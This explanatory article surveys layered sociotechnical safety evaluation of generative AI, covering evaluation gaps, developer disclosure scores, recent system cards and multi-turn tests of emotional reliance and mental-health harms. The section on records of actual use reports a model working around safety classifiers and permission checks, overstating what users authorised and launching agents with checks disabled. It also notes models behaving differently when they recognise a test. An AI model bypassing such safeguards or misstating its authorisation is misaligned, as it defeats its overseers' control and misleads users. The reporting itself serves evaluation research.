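# Layered sociotechnical safety evaluation of generative AI

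## What layered evaluation is and why it was proposed

Layered evaluation is a method of testing the safety of generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. Evaluators examine a system on its own, as people use it, and in a society where many people use it. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the method in October 2023 in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). They called it "sociotechnical" because generative AI needs both people and machines to work as intended, and both therefore affect whether it does harm.

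At the time, most safety testing examined only the model. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, the group's plain-language summary, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported that this was true of about 86% of published evaluations. Such tests can show that a chatbot gives false medical advice, but not whether anyone believes it or what happens to public trust in medicine if millions of people receive it.

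### From a harm to a verdict

An evaluation measures how a system performs or what effects it has, and a safety evaluation measures harm or the risk of harm. In an exploratory evaluation, a tester probes a system to see what they find. In a directed evaluation, the evaluator chooses a harm, operationalises it (turns the broad concept into something measurable), measures it and judges the result. Someone worried about bias in an image generator might operationalise bias as the association between gender and occupation, count how often the generator draws a woman when the prompt is "nurse", and decide whether the imbalance is acceptable.

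Most of the difficulty lies in operationalisation, because nobody can observe "bias" or "misinformation" directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, recommend defining the concept before building the instrument to measure it. Their running example is text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first picks the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then lists linguistic patterns that mark demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The count of each pattern in an output is one indicator, and the sum of the indicators is that output's score. After settling this, the evaluator decides who will do the counting (linguists, members of the groups, or paid crowdworkers) and writes their instructions. Keeping the definition separate lets people without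 technical training dispute it. They might point out, for example, that the patterns leave out common slurs, which more careful counting would not fix.

A poor operationalisation produces plausible numbers that mean little. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test of harmful stereotypes that scored how strongly a language model associated certain pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". Because the test partly measured harmless associations, its whole result was in doubt. A test can also measure its target well in one setting but be uninformative about another.

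The final verdict of an evaluation is a value judgment. The same rate of factual errors may be tolerable in a creative writing tool but far too high in a news app. A developer can commit in advance to a release threshold, a result that would delay, restrict or stop the model's release. Weidinger and colleagues argue that such thresholds must come from a legitimate source, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or deliberation that includes the people affected.

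### The three layers and their methods

The layers differ in what they examine. Capability evaluation tests a model or its parts in isolation. It usually examines the model's output, but it also covers the training data, the filters that block harmful content, and the energy the system uses to produce an answer.

Human interaction evaluation measures how using a system affects people and how they use it, which is often not how its designers intended. An evaluator may ask whether the system works equally well for different groups of users, or whether people come to rely on it too much. Weidinger and colleagues held that this layer always requires human participants. Some researchers had proposed using language models in place of people, but in 2023 Weidinger's group judged that technique too immature to support decisions about development.

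Systemic impact evaluation measures effects on institutions, the economy, public knowledge or the environment. Some of these effects exist only at scale. For example, if many writers rely on the same model, their work may become more alike, but nobody could see this by inspecting a single text. Other effects are present in every conversation but are too small to detect in any one of them.

For each layer Weidinger and colleagues list three families of methods, with the weaknesses of each:

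| Layer | Method | What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Human annotation | Has people rate outputs against set criteria | Slow and costly; raters seldom resemble the wider population |
| Capability | Benchmarking | Scores the system automatically on a fixed set of tasks | Often covers less than its name implies; answers may have leaked into the training data |
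| Capability | Adversarial testing, or red teaming | Tries to provoke harmful output | Depends on the testers' imagination and skill |
| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments | Studies participants under controlled conditions | Artificial settings; small samples miss small effects |
| Human interaction | User research | Observes, interviews or surveys users of a particular product | Findings often do not extend to other systems |
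| Human interaction | Passive monitoring | Studies records of real use | Rarely isolates causes |
| Systemic impact | Staged release and pilot studies | Watches one hospital, firm or agency adopt the system | Local results may not generalise; people are already exposed |
| Systemic impact | Impact assessments | Tracks indicators such as employment, or questions affected groups | Weak evidence of cause; assessments after the fact come too late to prevent harm |
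| Systemic impact | Forecasts and simulations | Projects effects from known capabilities or comparable technologies | Results hinge on assumptions |

Studies of the labour market show the weakness of forecasts most clearly. A forecaster can estimate how much a model's abilities overlap with the tasks of a job, but cannot tell from a large overlap alone whether the worker will become more productive or lose the job.

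### Misinformation at each layer

The paper's worked example is misinformation. In May 2023 an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped. Weidinger and colleagues propose measuring each part of such a sequence separately: whether a system produces false content, whether people believe it, and whether the error spreads to institutions that depend on shared information.

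At the capability layer, evaluators can measure factual accuracy by checking a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or by using a benchmark such as TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats false answers that it learned from human writing. Accuracy is an incomplete guide to harm, because a false output such as a generated video of a cat scuba diving misleads no one, and a genuine photograph can mislead many people when it is attached to a false claim. The paper therefore adds measures of how credible the output is and how relevant it is to public affairs, such as a coming election. Automated scores exist for how realistic an image looks, but critics have found that they match human perception poorly, so finding out whether an image convinces people requires an experiment with people.

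That experiment belongs to the human interaction layer, which covers deception and persuasion. Researchers can test whether participants recognise synthetic content, and whether their beliefs or political attitudes change after they see it. The results depend on who the participants are and what they already think. Earlier research on fake news found, counterintuitively, that warning labels on some false items made people more inclined to believe the items without labels. A developer that labels its model's images might therefore make other false images more convincing, and no test of the model would reveal this. Weidinger and colleagues also want experiments to measure whether participants start to doubt true evidence.

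Evaluations of systemic impact take measurements across whole populations, such as trust in the media over time or the share of synthetic material in what people read and watch. One study the paper cites tried to estimate whether people contribute less to public knowledge once they can ask a generative AI system. It compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with more and less access to such a system.

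The example shows that suitable measures exist, but the paper gathers them from many separate studies and does not apply the full set to any one system. It also gives no rule for combining them, for instance when a model makes few errors but people find those errors unusually persuasive. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) returns to the same example and recommends comparing results across the layers, but it also gives no formula for combining them.

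### The argument from system safety

The case for testing more than the model comes from safety engineering. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the computer followed this instruction. But catalyst had just entered the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The water flow therefore stayed low, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve discharged the reactor's contents into the atmosphere.

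Every component worked as specified. More reliable parts would not have prevented the accident, because it resulted from how the parts interacted. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. An engineer can examine a valve and estimate its reliability, the probability that it will meet its specification under given conditions, but whether the valve is safe depends on the plant around it.

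People and institutions are parts of the system too. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select the Rozo radio beacon. The printed chart used R for Rozo, but the computer used it for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and turned the aircraft toward mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations, including haste in the cockpit, poor feedback from the computer, gaps in the airline's training and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation data. Testing the computer against its specification would have missed most of them.

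Weidinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. A model is one component of a system, and a capability test measures only that component. This is a sound argument against inferring safety from capability tests alone, but evidence is still needed that experiments and social statistics will find the dangerous interactions. A chatbot is also harder to analyse than a reactor because its designers do not know in advance who will use it or for what. Weidinger and colleagues suggest writing out hypothetical uses, starting with high-risk ones, but concede that this cannot replace studying actual use.

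Leveson goes beyond measurement and treats safety as a control problem, in which designers, managers and regulators impose constraints on the system and check whether those constraints hold. Weidinger and colleagues accept a version of this when they write that developers need the means to delay a release or suspend a system already in use.

### What the framework leaves open

Weidinger and colleagues treat the three nested layers as equally important, and work on all of them can run in parallel. Before a model exists, researchers can study the psychology of persuasion or the economic effects of comparable technologies. As the misinformation example shows, they can also forecast harm to society in advance, but they can measure it only after society has adopted the system.

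The boundaries between layers are also gradual. Red teaming counts as capability evaluation when the tester records what harmful output the model will produce. The same session also provides evidence about human interaction if the tester records how much effort it took to obtain that output. The outer layers can influence the inner one too, since the opinions of the people who rate a model's answers shape its later behaviour. Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", and they do not claim that evaluating all three layers proves a system safe, because some harms will always escape evaluation.

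Four months earlier, *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) had divided the field differently, into two levels. The first, the "base system", is a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application. It has seven categories: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of people who prepare and moderate data. The second, "people and society", has five: people's trust and autonomy, inequality and violence, the concentration of power, effects on work and creative life, and effects on the environment and the wider ecosystem. Each base-system category connects to at least one societal category. For example, unequal performance across languages can contribute to the erasure of communities.

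Both schemes separate a system from its context, but they divide the context differently. Solaiman and colleagues place a user's overreliance on a chatbot and a shift in the labour market at the same level, whereas Weidinger and colleagues place overreliance under human interaction and the labour market shift under systemic impact. Separating them is useful because an experiment with a few hundred people can study overreliance but not the labour market. The schemes also draw the boundary between system and context differently for data work. Solaiman and colleagues count data workers' conditions as a feature of the base system, while Weidinger and colleagues count the harm these workers suffer from toxic material under human interaction.

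### The case for testing the model first

There are good reasons to begin with capability tests. A developer can run them early, on the training data or a small trial model, and safety engineers find that the cost of removing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life. Benchmarks are repeatable, so a developer can track one model during training and compare it with others. They also concern things the developer controls, such as data and filters, unlike public trust, which nobody controls. And some outputs, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, are unacceptable in any setting, so a developer can act on them without studying users first.

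Benchmarks can be expensive to run. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a large suite of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Long studies of people have other drawbacks, including the risk of exposing participants to harm.

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind accept most of this case and want evaluation to start when a developer first plans a system. But they argue that convenient benchmarks are less realistic, because a fixed test that a computer can run every day captures little of the setting in which harm occurs. Tests also become less informative with frequent use. Once developers tune a model to raise a score, the score stops being a good measure of anything else (Goodhart's law). Weidinger and colleagues therefore want the tests that support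 public assurances to be kept secret from the people who build the model.

Evidence from use can also improve the early tests. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues imagine a model that writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs would miss this problem. Once monitoring reveals it, developers can add a test of whether people can read the code.

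### The Collingridge dilemma

Choosing when to evaluate a technology involves a problem that the British historian of science David Collingridge called the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). According to Collingridge, nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and by the time they appear, the technology is often too embedded in society to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their social and economic lives.

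For AI developers, this means that when they evaluate a model during training, they can change almost anything about it but have little information to guide them. Once a system has millions of users, they can get far better information but have less power to change the outcome. Weidinger and colleagues think the dilemma may be somewhat milder for software, because developers can update a system after release, at some cost. But an update does nothing for a person who has already acted on a false belief. The paper proposes evaluating repeatedly, from planning through to monitoring after release.

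Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless either. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) notes that he criticised it himself and developed ideas for keeping a technology controllable. In medicine, late evidence has still changed how a product was used. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues describe how a US database of reported side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination. The vaccine was already in wide use, but health authorities could still add a warning and adjust the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

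## What published evaluations and company safety reports cover

In the repository that Weidinger and colleagues compiled for their 2023 paper, 85.6% of evaluations examined only the model, 9.1% examined human interaction, and 5.3% examined systemic impact.

The authors and their reviewers listed every evaluation they knew of by 10 October 2023. They accepted academic papers and online reports of evaluations applied to generative AI systems. An evaluation could be a set of test questions with a scoring rule, or a method such as red teaming or an experiment with users. They then coded each entry by layer, area of risk and the kind of output it examined. Three quarters of the entries dealt with text.

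The authors all worked at one AI company, and the repository contained only evaluations they and their reviewers already knew. They may have known benchmarks better than studies by economists or psychologists, in which case the repository overstates the share of capability tests.

### A systematic search

The same group and three more colleagues then searched more widely for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, combining terms for each kind of risk with the names of major models. They also followed citations, invited submissions through an online form and read system cards (also called model cards), the reports developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The search covered publications in English from January 2018 to 15 December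 2023 and found more than 200 evaluations.

Most evaluations still scored a model's output in isolation. Evaluations at the two outer layers were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harm and for harm to human autonomy, such as a chatbot using a person's trust to steer them into unsafe behaviour. The group found four evaluations of audio and none of video, although convincing voice and music generators already existed.

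The findings on individual risks changed more between the two reviews. In both, the group listed human autonomy and socioeconomic harm among the most neglected areas. It also listed leaks of private or hazardous information in 2023, but replaced this with malicious use in 2024. A shortage of evaluations in one risk area may therefore partly reflect where the reviewers looked.

Stereotypes and toxic content were the best-covered area, with 95 evaluations, but the coverage was narrow. Of these evaluations, 23% measured bias through the association between binary gender and occupation, and few looked at bias by age, religion, disability or nationality. Rauh and colleagues attributed part of the focus on gender and occupation to two datasets, Winogender and WinoBias, whose creators wanted to test whether a language model could work out which person a pronoun refers to. Other researchers reused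 the datasets as general tests of social bias, and the developers of the image generator DALL-E 2 adapted the basic design for images.

Rauh and colleagues suggest several reasons why evaluations concentrate on models. AI practitioners are familiar with automated benchmarks and favour them. Developers publish many capability results when they announce a model, which adds to the number of model evaluations. Outsiders can usually send prompts to a commercial model but cannot inspect its training data or filters.

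Counting evaluations only roughly measures how neglected an area is, because a benchmark that every developer runs counts once, the same as a single interview study. The shares reflect the variety of published methods, not how often developers applied a method to a particular product.

### How much detail developers disclose

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored how much anyone had disclosed about individual models. Between July and October 2025, they collected 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model. These are first-party evaluations, meaning the developer tests its own model. They added 248 sources that appeared after release, including peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards (public rankings of models by test score). Of these 248, 211 contained only third-party evaluations, which come from anyone other than the developer.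 In another 17, developers reported on their own models, and in the remaining 20, a developer reported on both its own models and those of others.

The team scored these sources on the seven base-system categories of Solaiman and colleagues, which run from bias to the labour of data workers. A report with no evaluation in a category scored 0. A vague statement, such as a claim that the developer checks for a problem, scored 1. A concrete result with little explanation, such as a benchmark score alone, received 2, and a result with enough detail to interpret received 3. For environmental and financial costs, the annotators looked for information on hardware and resource use. Two people independently scored a subset of 390 items to check their agreement.

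First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Reuel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between developers, countries and years. In that model, the odds of a higher score were about nine to a hundred times lower for first-party reports than for third-party evaluations, depending on the category.

Part of this gap comes from how the team collected its sources. They found third-party work by searching for evaluations in each category, so a paper on bias was included because it contained a bias evaluation. A release report was included because a model had come out, and it scored 0 in every category it omitted. The comparison is good evidence that third parties explain their tests more fully, but weaker evidence that they cover a typical model more completely, especially since they concentrated on popular American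 models, followed by Chinese ones.

Averages for five large developers show that disclosure was uneven. "Sensitive content" here means hate speech, violence and material offensive in some cultures.

| Category | Google | Meta | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Sensitive content | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
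| Environment | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.0 |
| Privacy | 1.27 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Financial cost | 0.67 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Data labour | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.0 |
| Overall | 1.30 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Meta scored 2.75 for environmental costs and Anthropic scored zero. Both train large models, so technical difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Budget size does not explain the scores either. Among reports published at release, academic developers averaged 0.77, companies and non-profits each averaged 0.56, and government bodies 0.36.

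These averages combine old and new releases, which can hide a decline. Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same developer and found that reporting had become less frequent and less detailed. Meta evaluated bias thoroughly for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the dataset. Google's and Anthropic's reporting changed in a similar way.

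Across all developers, the average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later. It rose slightly in 2024, then fell to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias was more erratic, falling from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rising to 1.09 in the next quarter. One or two developers can change these averages substantially, because the third quarter of 2022 includes only four models and the third quarter of 2025 only 11. The decline in environmental reporting is better supported than the trend in bias reporting.

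### Why developers leave gaps

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people involved in developing, evaluating or governing models at companies and non-profit developers. One company interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies report nothing because they do not want to look bad.

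Sensitive content received the most consistent attention. The interviews suggest this is because companies see toxic output as a threat to their reputation and find it easier to define and measure than most other social harms. Companies worry less about unequal performance for different groups because it seldom embarrasses them publicly.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the thin reporting on privacy and data labour partly to a lack of reliable methods. Energy use is also hard to translate into environmental harm, because the effect depends on the data centre's location, which some providers of computing power will not disclose. Only 15 of the 186 first-party reports (8%) mentioned the labour of data workers. Outsiders can do little to fill that gap unless the developer discloses how many people it employed, in which countries and for which tasks.

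But developers stopped reporting environmental costs that they had once described in detail, which a lack of methods cannot explain. The interviewees said that incentives had changed, and this fits the environmental scores better. Their explanation rests on a small sample, and the researchers had trouble recruiting people outside Europe and North America.

Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a report gave, not the quality of the evaluation, so a developer could earn a 3 by fully documenting a poor measure, such as the stereotype test that picked up the link between "Norwegian" and "salmon". They left out all five of Solaiman and colleagues' categories for people and society, because those effects depend on how people deploy a model. They also excluded joint tests with outside bodies on subjects such as biological weapons. The scores therefore cannot supply a new count for each layer,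 but they do show that disclosure is thin even for matters that developers can often examine before anyone uses the model.

### What recent system cards measure

System cards show more directly whether developers have moved beyond tests of the model. Anthropic published two in September 2026. The first, *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, covers a single model in two configurations, with looser safeguards for Mythos. The second, *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, followed three weeks later. OpenAI published a system card for its model GPT-6 Astra in the same month and also issued a shorter safety overview. Two companies cannot represent the whole industry, but their documents contain examples of every kind of evidence the framework calls for.

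| Kind of evidence | Developer and model | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Measured | Help with biological and chemical research, including weapons |
| Automated stand-in for people | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1; Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | Measured | Skill at running a covert influence campaign in a simulation |
| Data from actual use | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Measured | Unwanted actions by the model during use inside the company |
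| Data from actual use | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Measured | Misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on internal coding tasks |
| Data from actual use | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Mentioned as a safeguard | Monitoring of the model's use of tools after release |
| Systemic measure | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Measured | Pace of the company's own AI research |
| Systemic measure | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Mentioned | Pay and working conditions of data workers |

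#### Experts and weapons

Anthropic's exercises with human participants mainly addressed the risk that the model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated its "uplift" from 0 to 4. Uplift is the help the model gave beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Because there were so few raters and they disagreed so widely, the ratings are better treated as a summary of expert opinion than as a precise measurement.

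In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked in teams with language model specialists for 16 hours, planning how to make crops resistant to a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included experts in plant disease and three included general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this because every team used it.

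These exercises are a form of human interaction evaluation because they test what people can accomplish with a system. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried the errors into their plans. Scoring the model's answers alone could not have shown this. The participants stood in for people who might misuse the model, so the exercises provide no evidence about what happens to an ordinary person who asks it for medical advice or talks to it every evening.

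Anthropic used similar exercises for the next version, Mythos 5.2, released in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from the model's system card. In a scenario on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another on rare-earth metals, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no submission scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

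Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its second threshold for biological and chemical risk, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that the company had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. The objection applies to human studies in general, because without a release threshold a company is not bound by the results, however detailed they are.

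#### Simulated people

To assess manipulation, Anthropic tested how well a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, which lacks the usual safeguards, could plan and run a covert influence campaign against simulated targets. It used this variant so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The variant scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold.

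The company nevertheless classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning that models already score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them well, and because the targets were simulated instead of human. Both are reasonable grounds for doubt, but they apply equally to a reassuring score, so a model's failure against simulated targets would not establish that it is safe either.

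The test is still useful for comparing models. Anthropic found that a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 was more capable at such campaigns than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Developers can use that ranking to notice when this ability is rising. Finding out whether the campaigns change anyone's beliefs would require an experiment with people.

#### Tests of "user wellbeing"

Some evaluations have names that suggest they cover the human interaction layer, but they measure only the model. Anthropic's standard safety tests cover "user wellbeing", including conversations about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. The company says these tests assess how the model handles requests. A high score means the model gave replies the evaluators considered appropriate, but the tests don't measure whether a distressed person felt better, sought help or came back to the chatbot every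 night.

Tests of replies can still catch serious problems. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company largely corrected this by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions an application gives a model) of claude.ai, its own chat service. It did not have to change the models themselves, which supports the case for evaluating the whole system. But the correction would not cover a service that another company built on the same models with different instructions.

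Developers can make these tests more realistic by using real conversations. Anthropic takes conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles that users shared through its feedback button, and has a newer model continue them from the middle. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies and sometimes handled the situation less well. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so the test shows whether it can change course after a bad start, which a fixed list of single questions would miss. The test still measures only the model's next reply, not its effect on the user, because the user is no longer there to respond.

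#### Records of actual use

Monitoring can reveal behaviour that testers did not think to provoke. When Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with the permission checks disabled. All these cases together made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. The model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

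OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for severe misaligned behaviour as the earlier model Sol. Behaviour is misaligned when it goes against what the model's developer or user intends. Realistic tasks are useful because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that this "evaluation awareness" limits its other alignment tests. The company has also begun to monitor every public use in which Astra operates tools.

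Both companies thus have data from real use, and they examined it mainly for misconduct by the model. A monitor for disabled permission checks will not detect that a user has stopped verifying the model's answers, because the model has not misbehaved.

#### Effects on society

Evidence of systemic effects is the scarcest. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on employment, public knowledge or the environment. It includes a test of election integrity, but this test also examines the model's responses rather than an actual election.

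The nearest thing to a systemic measure is Anthropic's tracking of whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. This tracking fits the definition of systemic impact evaluation because it measures an effect on an institution under working conditions. Its purpose is to warn of catastrophic risk from automated research, and it covers one company with unusually good access to its own data. A hospital or school system that adopted the same model would need its own records to measure the equivalent effect.

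Anthropic also mentions the people who compare and test model outputs for it through outside platforms. It commits to fair pay and safe workplaces and refers to wellness standards in its contracts, but gives no figures on wages, hours or health. Such a statement would probably score 1 out of 3 on Reuel and colleagues' scale.

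## Automated tests for harms that arise between people and chatbots

Some of the harm a chatbot can do builds up over many conversations. A lonely person may come to prefer the chatbot to their friends, or someone with a delusion may become more convinced of it because the chatbot keeps agreeing. Exposing vulnerable people to such risks in an experiment would be hard to justify, so developers use recorded or simulated conversations and have a language model grade the chatbot's replies.

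### Why static tests miss these harms

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) call these effects interaction harms in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. They find three faults in static tests, which examine prompts and replies in isolation.

Most static tests grade one reply to one prompt, so they can miss harm that builds through repetition and behaviour that emerges only after several turns. An affectionate remark may be harmless once but harmful if repeated in every message for a month. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models' expressions of selfhood, emotion or a relationship with the user appear disproportionately later in a conversation.

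Static tests are also designed for one typical user, but people differ in expertise and state of mind, and models adapt their responses to the user. Researchers have found that models respond more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English, and that they refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who the user appears to be.

The remaining fault is weak construct validity, meaning that a test does not measure the concept it is supposed to measure. A grader can identify manipulative language in a reply, but this does not show that the language changed anyone's decision. A grader also cannot tell from an empathetic reply whether the user became dependent on the chatbot.

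Ibrahim and colleagues call a test interactive if it follows a conversation over several turns or measures effects on users. An automated conversation with a simulated user (a language model that plays the part of a person) can therefore qualify without human participants. A study in which people only rate single replies does not qualify. Under the three-layer framework, a simulated conversation is still capability evaluation, because no person uses the system.

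### OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance and mental health

OpenAI introduced two tests of this kind in October 2025. One covers emotional reliance, which OpenAI describes as unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. The other, called "mental health", covers conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, but not self-harm, which has separate tests.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describe the procedure:

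1. OpenAI assembles conversations that represent difficult examples from production data, its records of actual use. It concentrates on cases that its existing models handled badly.
2. The model under test writes the next reply. The conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain undesired behaviour from past models, much as in Anthropic's test with conversations that users shared.
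3. A language model grades the reply against OpenAI's policy on the subject.
4. OpenAI reports a score called not_unsafe, the share of replies that contain nothing the policy disallows. A perfect score is 1.

OpenAI used the tests to compare two versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The August 2025 version scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health. The October version, which OpenAI developed with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, scored 0.976 and 0.926. The mental health scores mean that the August version broke the policy in 73% of the test conversations and the October version in 7%.

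Part of this improvement may come from the choice of conversations. A test built around the failures of existing models gives those models low scores by design, and a different model may do better on it even if it is no safer overall. For the same reason, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average use. On OpenAI's older test for users who express intent to harm themselves, the score rose much less, from 0.874 to 0.933.

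The scores also depend on what the policy treats as a bad reply, and experts sometimes disagree about that. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the physicians and psychologists advising OpenAI disagreed as much as 29% of the time on whether a response was desirable. A grading model can apply one policy consistently to cases on which clinicians disagree, but that does not show which clinicians are right, so scores given to three decimal places look more exact than they are.

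OpenAI also estimates how often undesired replies occur in practice from A/B tests, in which it gives different versions of a model to different groups of real users. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test, but OpenAI found with high statistical confidence that it did better with real users. For GPT-5.1 Instant, both the emotional reliance test and the A/B tests pointed to a decline since October, though the A/B result was uncertain.

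Both results for GPT-5.1 Thinking could be correct. The prepared conversations are close to a worst case, and a model can improve in ordinary conversations while getting worse in extreme ones. The measurements from real users also have a weakness, because undesired replies are so rare that a small A/B test contains few of them.

### Conversations with simulated users

In a prepared conversation, the user's messages are replies to an older model. They stay the same whatever the new model would have said, so the test cannot show how the conversation would have gone with the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests that instead use a simulated user, whose messages respond to what the model has just written. The simulated user is adversarial, so the conversations are harder than ordinary ones. The grader checks every message from the model, not only the last, and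 the score is the share of messages that comply with the policy.

OpenAI published results from these simulations in May 2026 and again, with newer models, in August in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026):

| Model | Card | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | May | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | August | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.913 |
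| GPT-5.5 Instant | August | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | August | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.901 |

The self-harm score for GPT-5.3 Instant fell from 0.924 to 0.816 between the two cards, although the model has the same name in both. OpenAI explains that its policies, graders and test data change over time and that it tests the latest version of each older model. Readers can therefore compare models within one card, but they cannot track a trend across cards or compare these scores directly with those from October 2025.

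In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse on self-harm than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it was replacing. OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies when it tried Sol with real users. It released Sol and said it would investigate the disparity. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra had improved on Sol in all three areas.

A score based on the share of messages that comply with a policy is easy to misread. If each conversation contains 25 replies, a score of 0.96 means an average of one violation per conversation, whether the violations are concentrated in a few conversations or spread across many. Checking every message helps to find behaviour that emerges late in a conversation. It is less suited to detecting the cumulative harm that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, because a chatbot that expresses affection two hundred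 times, each time within the policy, can still score 1.

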